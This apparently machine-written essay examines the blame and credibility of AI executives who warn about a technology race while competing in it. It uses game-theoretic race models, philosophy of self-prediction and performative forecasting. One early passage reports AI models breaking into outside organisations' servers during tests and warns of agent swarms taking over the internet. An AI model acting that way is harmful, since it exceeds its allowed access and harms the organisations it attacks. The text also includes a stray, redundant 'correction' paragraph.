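# Moral and Epistemic Responsibility in Technology Races: Participants as Both Observers and Causes of a Risk

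## The question and the terms needed to judge it

The study of moral and epistemic responsibility in technology races concerns people who help develop a dangerous technology and also describe its danger. Physicists did both with the atomic bomb, and executives and researchers at AI companies do both now. Other people have to judge whether to blame them and whether to believe them, and one judgement does not always determine the other.

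In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, became a clear example of a participant who is both an observer and a cause of a risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay asked the industry to slow down but not to stop training new models, and Anthropic kept building them. OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of the startup Hugging Face, and Amodei noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, so he knew about this kind of failure partly because his own company had produced it. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models hacked into three outside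 organisations during tests, although some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

*AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) asked what it means to give such a warning while still competing to make the technology more powerful. This raises the more general question of whether one person can be both a reliable observer of a risk and a cause of it. That is logically possible, just as a driver can read the speedometer correctly while accelerating. But an executive has money, reputation and past decisions at stake in the forecast, and those interests could bias it in either direction. Amodei mentions accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit one's own firm. An executive might equally play down a danger to keep investors and staff.

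The position is older than 2026. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that some industry leaders had previously voiced their concerns only in private. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and another signatory, had left Google that month to speak more freely. Both details suggest that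 insiders had expressed milder views in public than they held.

The sentence assigns no task to anyone, so an executive could agree with every word and change nothing at work. Hendrycks wanted it that way because a long list of proposals would have split the signatories. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a six-month pause on the largest models, and it drew more than 1,000 signatures but few from the leading AI companies. One possible explanation is that executives will sign a warning only when it requires nothing of them. Another, from Amodei's essay, is that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The signatures alone don't show which explanation is right.

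### Races and participants

A technology race is a contest in which several parties develop the same technology and each fears the others will get there first. The definition includes this fear because it causes much of the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* is the top of the range from which the teams draw their capabilities, so a high *μ* means that capability matters more than risk-taking.

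Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Giving up a small amount of safety raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. It also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team settles on a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to about 67%. With no enmity, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. No team in the model is stupid or misinformed about the odds, which is arguably the point most relevant to blame.

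*Correction to the last sentence above, which has a drafting slip in it: it should read only "No team in the model is stupid or misinformed about the odds."*

Each team chooses its best response to the others, and the combined responses create the danger. A participant could therefore forecast a race accurately, act sensibly by ordinary business standards, and still help create a very high risk.

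Races differ in structure. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose progress may permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper opens with Hassabis and Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined it. A participant who would stop if others did has a different defence from one who would continue regardless, but their outward behaviour is the same while the race lasts.

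Some behavioural evidence also fits the emphasis on fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development. However, a laboratory game is very different from boardroom decisions.

A participant, or position-holder, is anyone whose role gives them some control over the work of a competitor in the race, such as an executive, researcher, funder or official. Officials count because both states and companies race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of falling behind a rival could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Control comes in degrees, and a chief executive has far more than a new engineer.

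A weather forecaster can be wrong about a storm but cannot cause it. A participant who forecasts a technology race also helps to steer it, and rivals may act on the forecast itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts a similar contrast that the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew between forecasts of natural and social events.

### Four senses of responsibility

Someone having a seizure may thrash about and injure a bystander. *Responsibility, prudence and health promotion* uses this case to distinguish causal from moral responsibility, because the person caused the injury but does not deserve blame for it. Even the weather can be causally responsible for something. In a race, a participant's causal contribution is the risk their conduct adds, and its size depends on how one measures it.

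Blame is responsibility for past conduct, and it requires more than having caused a harm. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to do something about a risk, whether or not one is to blame for it. An official who takes office in the middle of a race may have such a duty from the first day. Epistemic responsibility is being answerable for how one forms, checks and shares beliefs. An executive who avoids asking for worrying test results fails to meet this responsibility, even if the product turns out to be harmless.

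These can fall on different people after a single event. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) discusses the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's safety operator was the main person to blame, while Uber took on the legal duty to make amends.

Lima and Cha list five usual conditions for blame: moral agency, causation, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Executives and researchers are plainly moral agents, but the other four conditions need more care.

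**Causation.** Many people contribute to a new technology, and its effects are hard to predict. For these reasons, *Varieties of responsibility* (van de Poel and Sand, 2018) treats how to allocate responsibility among innovators as a philosophical problem in its own right. A participant can also argue that the risk would have been much the same without them.

**Knowledge.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John may have pressed it freely, but if he had no idea what it did, he can plead ignorance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers mostly require awareness or true belief rather than knowledge in the strict sense. Lima and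 Cha think the unpredictability of AI makes the knowledge condition hard to meet for developers, but a developer who has publicly predicted a catastrophe can hardly plead ignorance of that danger. Such a developer can still say that they knew the race was dangerous but believed their company was making it less so. Whether that excuses anything depends on how carefully they formed the belief, so judging their blame requires judging their epistemic responsibility.

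**Freedom.** Lima and Cha count people as free unless they are under age or mentally impaired. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, requires that nobody coerced the agent and that the agent had the means to act. Commercial pressure is not coercion in the way a threat of violence is. Lack of means is a better excuse, at least for junior staff who could not slow their company if they tried.

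Lima and Cha take **wrongdoing** for granted because they write about wrongful acts. In a race, whether a participant has done wrong is often the point in dispute. If a company's presence lowers the total risk, joining may be permissible or even admirable. If no catastrophe has happened, participants can be blamed only for exposing people to the risk.

### A model with three companies

A small example with invented numbers helps distinguish these ideas. Three equal companies each choose either to race, developing as fast as they can, or to pace, deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The chance of catastrophe over a fixed period depends only on how many of them race.

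| Companies racing | Chance of catastrophe | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – |
| One | 10% | 8 percentage points |
| Two | 18% | 8 percentage points |
| Three | 20% | 2 percentage points |

The 2% in the first row stands for danger that pacing does not remove, perhaps from systems the companies have already built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a danger of this kind, in which existing capabilities that are ahead of safety continue to produce risk even during a pause. The small last step stands for crowding, meaning that a third company adds little risk once two are racing. So a company that switches from racing to pacing lowers the risk by 8 percentage points if at most one other company is racing, and by 2 if both others are.

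The three-company example is cruder than Fudenberg and Koh's two models, but anyone can check its arithmetic. It leaves out profits, and no company in it has a lead, keeps a secret or changes course halfway. In both of their models, by contrast, the more advanced firm alone sets the level of danger, so a trailing firm adds nothing to it directly.

### The questions to ask

Someone judging a participant or themselves can work through eight questions. The order matters somewhat because later answers depend on earlier ones.

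1. **What does the participant expect, apart from what the participant intends to do?** An executive who puts the risk at 20% may be counting the company's own decision to race as if it were a fact of nature.
2. **Does publishing the forecast change the race?** Predictions about society help to shape what happens, as Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, stresses, so a warning might calm rivals or spur them on.
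3. **How much of the risk does the participant add?** Without some measure, nobody can tell a major contribution from a trivial one.
4. **Would someone else have done the same?** This is the replacement excuse, and if it holds it weakens the causal part of the case for blame.
5. **Does a careful participant make the race safer?** Many who join a race say so, and if they are right they may have done nothing wrong.
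6. **What did the participant have a duty to find out and to disclose?** Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who chose not to look, and outsiders often depend on facts that only the companies hold.
7. **How far should outsiders believe the warning?** Governments and the public may have to act before better evidence arrives, on the word of people with a stake in the outcome.
8. **Should the participant stay, speak out, leave or slow down?** Blame concerns what a person has already done, and a participant who still has some control also has to decide what to do next.

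## Separating a participant's forecast from the participant's decision

Suppose the chief executive of one company in the three-company model tells a reporter that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. That is the table's figure for three companies racing, so the executive has assumed that their own company will race. An outside analyst could make the same assumption as a prediction about someone else, but the executive also decides whether the company races.

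Published figures can hide the same assumption. In the blog post *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) quotes a range of 10–25% from Wikipedia for Amodei's probability of "something bad happening". The range is second-hand and comes with no account of what Anthropic does in the futures it covers. When someone forecasts an outcome that depends on their own choice, the forecast reflects both their evidence and their plans, and listeners can't separate the two from a single number.

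### Observing oneself and deciding

The physicist Niels Bohr used to say that we are both actors and spectators in the drama of existence. The two roles can conflict when someone who ought to be deciding a matter treats it as a spectator would.

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and expects to gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save the money or repair his home. He says he is only predicting that he will gamble, not defending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White considers this a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for hiding one's own freedom from oneself. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre describes a man who has sincerely sworn off gambling but finds at the table that his resolution won't restrain him unless he makes it again.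 White's friend treats his bad record as settling what he will do, while Sartre's gambler wishes his earlier resolution would settle it. An executive can make either mistake, by citing competitive pressure as proof that the company will race or by citing last year's safety policy as proof that it won't.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between the two roles with a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. Anscombe called the shopper's kind of knowledge practical knowledge, meaning that a person knows what they are doing because they mean to do it, without having to watch themselves. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation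 and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes a belief as supposed to match the world and an intention as supposed to make the world match it. "We will race" can express either one. If the company then paces, an analyst who said "we will race" made a wrong forecast, whereas an executive who said it may simply have changed plans.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) applies a similar contrast to knowledge of one's own mind. As Liu and Price explain, I find out what I believed yesterday from evidence such as memory, but I find out whether I believe that it is raining now by considering whether it is raining. Intentions are much the same. Someone wondering whether they will accept a job normally thinks about the job. If they study their own past behaviour instead, they are treating themselves as they would a stranger.

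In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić criticizes people who settle a question that is up to them by predicting from evidence what they will do, instead of weighing the reasons for and against doing it. He calls this "epistemic evasion." White thinks this criticism goes too far. Suppose you ought to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but past calls suggest that you will end up saying something cruel. You can predict this and still accept that the words would be yours. Since you may not keep a resolution to be kind once you are talking, sending a kind email may be the responsible thing to do. If White is right, people may consider predictions of their later choices when making an earlier one, but they can't use a prediction in place of the choice they face now.

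### Odds on a choice one is still making

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended a stronger claim about that present choice, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) splits the claim into a weak thesis, that people choosing among options must regard each of them as a serious possibility, and a strong thesis, that they should not assign the options any probabilities.

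In the main argument, an executive who is choosing between pacing and racing, and prefers pacing, can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the company paces and nothing if it races. The executive can buy the ticket and then pace, which guarantees the $100, so it is worth buying at any price below $100. The highest acceptable price is therefore $100. On a standard view, the highest price a person will pay for a bet, divided by the prize, measures how strongly they believe they will win. Here the ratio is 1, so the executive must be certain of pacing. Racing is then no longer a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is no longer an option, which leaves the executive with no choice to make.

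Levi concludes that such prices don't measure beliefs about one's own options. Liu and Price make a similar point by treating the ticket as a bonus attached to one option. A person's willingness to buy the ticket depends on what they want to do, so it isn't evidence of what they expect to do.

Levi thinks these probabilities are useless for deciding, though not contradictory in themselves. An example of White's helps to show why. You are lying in bed and judge that you will probably stay there. If you took that as a reason to get up, acting on it would undermine the prediction, and it makes no more sense as a reason to stay.

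Several philosophers have rejected the strong thesis. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, argues that when offering a bet changes the odds, the bet measures the probability poorly, but the probability may still exist. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, agrees that the probabilities people assign to their own actions are hard to measure but not incoherent, and argues that they are even part of how people decide. According to Joyce, as one option comes to look better, a person grows more confident of choosing it, and that confidence is partly self-fulfilling. But Joyce also says that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

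Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, objects that people who are deliberating are plainly uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He adds that they have better evidence than onlookers, since they know their own minds. In one of his examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either, which seems absurd.

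Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find such gaps harmless. An airport arrivals board shows nothing useful while its flaps are spinning, but this doesn't discredit the idea of an arrival time. They also suspect that much of the dispute is about how to use the word "credence" (degree of belief). Joyce accepts that people may ignore evidence about what they are likely to choose while they are deliberating, and Liu and Price regard this as most of what Levi's side wanted.

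The executive's forecast has the same structure as Hájek's holiday example, with a catastrophe in place of the worry. If Levi is right, an executive who is still deciding has no probability for racing, and so no single probability for catastrophe. If Hájek is right, the executive has both, but by Joyce's own rule the probability for racing can't serve as a reason to race. On either view, the executive can use the risk of catastrophe if the company races and the risk if it paces. Frank Ramsey observed in 1929, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*.

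### Treating one's own misconduct as a fixed fact

A participant's later choices raise a different problem, because even Levi allows people to predict their own later choices. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the standard example famous in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but never does the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could do the review after agreeing to it, but would in fact never get around to it.

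Actualists hold that what people ought to do depends partly on what they would freely do afterwards, so the professor ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what people could do. On their view the professor ought to agree, because the best course available is to agree and write the review.

A technology company can be in the same position. Suppose its best option is to train a more powerful model and hold it back if the safety tests go badly, its second best is not to train the model, and its worst is to train the model and release it despite bad results. Suppose also that if the company trained the model, it would in fact release it despite bad results. An actualist would tell the company not to train the model, while a possibilist would tell it to train the model and hold it back if the tests go badly.

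Following the possibilist's advice only halfway leads to the worst result, while the actualist seems to let people escape a duty by being unreliable. White quotes David Enoch's example of someone who is told to save a drowning child and replies "but I'm not gonna", which is no excuse even if the prediction is accurate.

One compromise is to use probabilities. If the first-rate offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0, and the professor would do the review with probability *p*, then agreeing is worth 10*p* and declining is worth 6. The professor should therefore agree only when *p* is above 60%. This at least accounts for the professor's unreliability and the stakes. White points out that this approach can favour a first step that will probably come to nothing. A man who has committed a serious crime may have good reason to enter a police station even if he will probably lose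 his nerve and walk out. An executive might likewise have reason to propose a joint slowdown while doubting that they would keep to it.

White nevertheless thinks that expected value permits too much. In his example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will make him popular. Revealing it now may have the higher expected value, but Pierre had already taken popularity into account when he judged that he ought to stay silent. His prediction gives him no new reason to talk, and he is only using it to ignore his reason to stay silent.

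Participants may cite their own future misconduct as a reason to take precautions, but not as a reason to begin it early. An executive who argues, "We'll end up racing next year anyway, so we may as well take the revenue now," is reasoning like Pierre, provided that the revenue didn't justify racing in the first place. Another executive who also expects to give in to commercial pressure tries to prevent it by bringing in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, before the pressure arrives.

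### When the fixed fact is a rival or one's own company

Predicting a rival's choices differs from predicting one's own. The participant doesn't make the rival's choices, so estimating them doesn't evade a decision. Possibilists can accept such estimates too, since their view concerns the best course open to the agent, who can't perform other people's actions.

But a participant can influence a rival's conduct without controlling it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. This warning is the right kind of forecast because it predicts how rivals would respond to a particular act. Evidence that they are racing now would not be enough to support it, because nobody has stopped.

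A dispute in November 2026 was partly about whether a company's decision to stop should depend on its forecast of what rivals will do. The writer Scott Alexander had argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which requires companies to stop whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. On that view, the duty to stop doesn't depend on how rivals respond. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more limited plan, in which a company pauses first and resumes training if others do not follow. The company would learn how rivals respond by pausing, so a participant who is unsure about rivals has an option besides stopping for good and carrying on.

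Participants forecast a rival's conduct and decide their own, but their company's conduct falls somewhere in between. A new engineer may have to predict the company's strategy much as a journalist would. A chief executive mostly can't treat it as something to predict, because it is largely the executive's own decision, and a board member with one vote partly predicts it and partly decides it. A reasonable rule is to treat the company's conduct as one's own decision to the extent that deciding differently would change it. This guards against a familiar failure in which the executive takes the board's wishes as given, the board takes the executive's plan as given, and each describes the company's course as the other's decision.

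### A forecaster who is part of the forecast

Even an honest participant would find it hard to predict a system that includes themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Such an agent can model the environment in every detail and never has to reason about itself. Embedded agents are part of the world they act on, so they also have to reason about themselves, using models small enough to fit inside that world.

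MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that an agent that modelled its whole environment in detail would also have to model itself in detail, and that this self-model would need to be as big as the agent. Any forecaster who is part of the world being forecast therefore has to simplify. A company can easily do this by assuming that it will carry on as before, but that assumption ignores its leaders' ability to change what it does.

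*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even full information about a free agent that doesn't choose at random would not always make its action predictable. For example, an agent might do the opposite of any prediction it sees. Few executives would go that far, but many would reconsider a plan after reading an alarming forecast that assumed they would carry it out.

Research on embedded agency also includes a puzzle about an agent choosing between $5 and $10. In ordinary logic, "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" counts as true whenever the agent does not take the $10. Suppose the agent proves that sentence and therefore takes the $5. The sentence is then true because the agent did not take the $10, and nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. A company that is sure it will race runs some risk of a similar mistake, because its leaders will never see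 pacing tried and so can believe almost anything about what it would have done.

### Why a participant owes a conditional forecast

In the three-company model, a better forecast would include how the other two companies respond to one company's choice. Suppose that if one company races, the other two will also race. If it paces, both others also pace with probability *q*, and otherwise neither does. The risk if the company paces is then *q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 18%. With *q* at 0.3, that is 0.6% + 12.6%, or 13.2%.

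| The company | The other two | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Both race | 20% |
| Paces | Both race | 18% |
| Paces | Both pace | 2% |
| Paces | 30% chance that both pace, otherwise both race | 13.2% |

The company's decision to race therefore adds 6.8 percentage points to the forecast risk, which nobody could work out from the 20% headline figure alone. An executive who put even odds on racing would give a headline figure of 16.6%, halfway between 20% and 13.2%. If that executive then firmly decided to race, the figure would rise by 3.4 points without the technology becoming any more dangerous.

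The problem is worst when the forecaster is certain to race. The headline forecast then gives no weight to the risk under pacing, so it would be the same whether that risk were 19% or 1%. Outsiders would not learn how much a change of course could reduce the risk, which is probably what they most need to know from the person able to make that change.

A participant who publishes a risk estimate should publish a conditional forecast, which states the risk separately for each course of action the participant could realistically take. The forecast should include how others would respond to each course, and the participant should state separately which course they intend to follow. They can also include predictions of their own later lapses, labelled as such so that readers don't mistake a failing for an outside constraint.

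A conditional forecast should give the risk that would result from pacing, which can differ from the risk that an outsider would infer from hearing about it. People who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, but calling one doesn't make death more likely. Similarly, if a company suddenly paced, outsiders might suspect that it had seen something frightening in its tests and raise their estimate of the danger, even though the pacing had reduced it.

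This doesn't require precise estimates, since a range or even a ranking of the options is enough. The value of *q* is especially doubtful, and each change of 0.1 in it moves the result by 1.6 points, but a doubtful number that people can see is better than one hidden in a headline. In this model, the ranking doesn't depend on *q*, because pacing gives 18% even if nobody follows. A more complicated model could reverse the ranking, for instance if careful companies make the race safer by staying in it.

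The format also helps compare plans. Under Irving's plan, a company that nobody followed would resume racing and the risk would return to 20%, ignoring any benefit from the pause itself. With *q* at 0.3, the total risk is 14.6%, a little worse than the 13.2% from pacing regardless. The two plans would match if the chance of both others following under Irving's plan rose to about 38%. The disagreement is then about whether a temporary pause would persuade rivals more often than a permanent one, which is hard to say.

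### Amodei's dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects forecasts that leave out the forecaster's own choices. He recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong because the size of the risks was "something we could change with our actions", so the question was how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

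He is right that there is no single probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what the builders do. In the three-company model it ranges from 2% to 20%. Amodei had taken a similar view before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, which is a conditional forecast without numbers.

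The companies' choices change the odds, but the outcome in each row of the table still depends partly on chance. Amodei accepts that the risks can never be precisely zero, but he writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and adds that Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing while setting a safer example. That need is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

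The claim's plausibility also depends on who "we" are. Together, the three companies in the model can reduce the risk to 2%. One company acting alone can guarantee a reduction only to 18%, though the expected risk is 13.2% if there is a 30% chance that both others follow. Amodei mentions both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so his "we" presumably includes both. That makes the claim more plausible but leaves open what Anthropic can achieve by itself.

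Amodei's condition for stopping has a related weakness. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is close to the possibilist's standard because it depends on what is possible. Professor Procrastinate can review the paper, but the student still ends up without a job. Under this condition, a company that believed safe AI was possible would never have to stop, even if it expected that it and its rivals would build unsafe AI. A stricter promise would be to stop if the risk, given what the companies were likely to do, rose above a stated level.

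Amodei also treats Anthropic's continued AI development as more fixed than his argument allows. *The Adolescence of Technology* described humanity as "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", although Anthropic is one of the companies handing over that power. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". That may be true for the whole world, but by promising that Anthropic would stop under some conditions, Amodei concedes that it can. Anthropic's forecast should therefore include stopping as an option, even if Amodei has good reasons to reject it.

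Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes much the same complaint about a specific offer. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic is not adopting that on its own. Guessing that six more generations of models would bring the company to a point of no return, Häggström calculates that the 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. His stronger point is that Anthropic could wait longer or abandon the project, so its choice is not just between 14 days and full speed.

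By rejecting the dice analogy, Amodei has committed himself to estimating the risk under each of those courses: 14 days, 60 to 90 days without waiting for a law, and stopping. He has also committed himself to a harder comparison, with a world in which Anthropic doesn't exist, because he says the company could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be in that world. Someone who rolls dice with fixed odds can blame a disaster on bad luck, but Amodei holds that the odds depend on what the builders choose. If Anthropic chose badly and disaster followed, luck would not be a full defence.

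## Checking whether a public forecast changes the race

A company can change the odds of a catastrophe by racing or slowing down, and also by publishing a forecast, because rivals, officials and investors read the forecast and act on it. The sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas stated this idea in 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." A company that believes its rivals are racing will spend, hire and cut corners to keep up, even if that belief is false.

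Twenty years later another sociologist, Robert Merton, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts, and depositors hurry to take out their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour comes true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He called the result a "reign of error". *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2019) explains that people can then cite whatever happens as proof that the prediction was right from the start.

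Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their own belief helped to produce the outcome. Technology races fit this only partly, since many executives know that companies race largely because they fear each other. Knowing this doesn't free them from the race. Once a bank run has started, even a depositor who knows that the bank was sound that morning has good reason to join the queue. If everyone in a race understood that their own beliefs helped to cause it, the race would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy by Biggs's definition, but it would be just as hard to leave.

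The philosopher Karl Popper used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for the influence of a prediction on the event predicted. In the Greek legend, Laius abandons his baby son, Oedipus, to escape a prophecy that the boy will kill him. As a result, Oedipus grows up among strangers and later kills Laius in a fight, not knowing that Laius is his father.

Predictions can also prevent what they predict. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares the city. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a modern equivalent, in which a forecast about the spread of a disease leads to drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked. It would be unfair to penalize the forecaster for that, but a warning that worked can look the same afterwards as one that was always baseless.

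A warning about a technology race often predicts both that the technology could cause a catastrophe and that the speaker's rivals will build it regardless. The first prediction tends to be self-defeating because it gives people a reason to be careful, while the second tends to be self-fulfilling because it gives them a reason to hurry. Executives often make both predictions in the same speech, and the effect on the race depends on which one their listeners act on.

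### Forecasts that stay true once published

Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. But as Perdomo recounts, in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it.

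In the simplest version, the forecast is a single number *x*, the share of rivals who will race. Let *f*(*x*) be the share who do race after reading the forecast. The forecast comes true if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Shares run from 0 to 1, so *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1. Suppose that *f* is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes behaviour jump. Then *f*(*x*) must equal *x* for at least one value of *x* from 0 to 1, because *f*(*x*) can't move from above *x* to below it without equalling it somewhere. Such a value is called a fixed point.

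The function *f* may have several fixed points. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is 0.1 for every forecast up to 0.4, because few companies feel threatened. It then rises in a straight line to 0.9 between 0.4 and 0.6, and stays at 0.9 for higher forecasts. In this case, forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all come true.

A small error in the forecast of 0.5 grows with each revision. If the forecaster publishes 0.49 instead, 46% of rivals race. Revising the forecast to 0.46 leads 34% to race, and revising it again to 0.34 leads 10% to race. Starting from 0.51, the same process raises the share to 54%, then 66%, then 90%. Near 0.1 or 0.9, small errors disappear at the next revision, so a forecaster who keeps correcting the figure will almost certainly end up at one of those two values.

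Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if no rival races and rises evenly as more rivals race, reaching 20% if all of them do. Both figures come from the three-company model, but this example leaves out that model's crowding effect.

| Published forecast | Share who then race | Average squared error | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 11% |
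| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18.2% |

A forecast of either 0.9 or 0.1 will be exactly right once published, but publishing 0.9 leaves the world with 14.4 percentage points more risk than publishing 0.1. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't clear the forecaster of responsibility, because an accurate forecast may have helped cause the race it predicted.

This result can fail if the response to a forecast is not continuous. Suppose a government steps in if and only if the published chance of catastrophe is 10% or more, and that stepping in cuts the real chance from 20% to 5%. Any forecast of at least 10% then produces a risk of 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no single figure can be accurate. Perdomo constructs a similar case and shows that a forecaster could still be right on average by choosing at random between two nearby figures, but this is little help to an executive making one announcement.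 A conditional forecast works better here, giving the risk as 20% if the government stays out and 5% if it steps in.

### Two standards for a forecast that affects its subject

Perdomo and three colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

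The paper defines two standards. Both use a loss function, which gives better predictions lower scores. The notation *D*(*θ*) refers to the outcomes that follow when the forecaster publishes *θ*.

- A forecast *θ* is **performatively stable** if no other forecast would have scored better on *D*(*θ*), the outcomes that *θ* itself produced.
- A forecast *θ* is **performatively optimal** if its score on *D*(*θ*) is at least as good as the score any other forecast *φ* would get on *D*(*φ*), the outcomes that *φ* would have produced.

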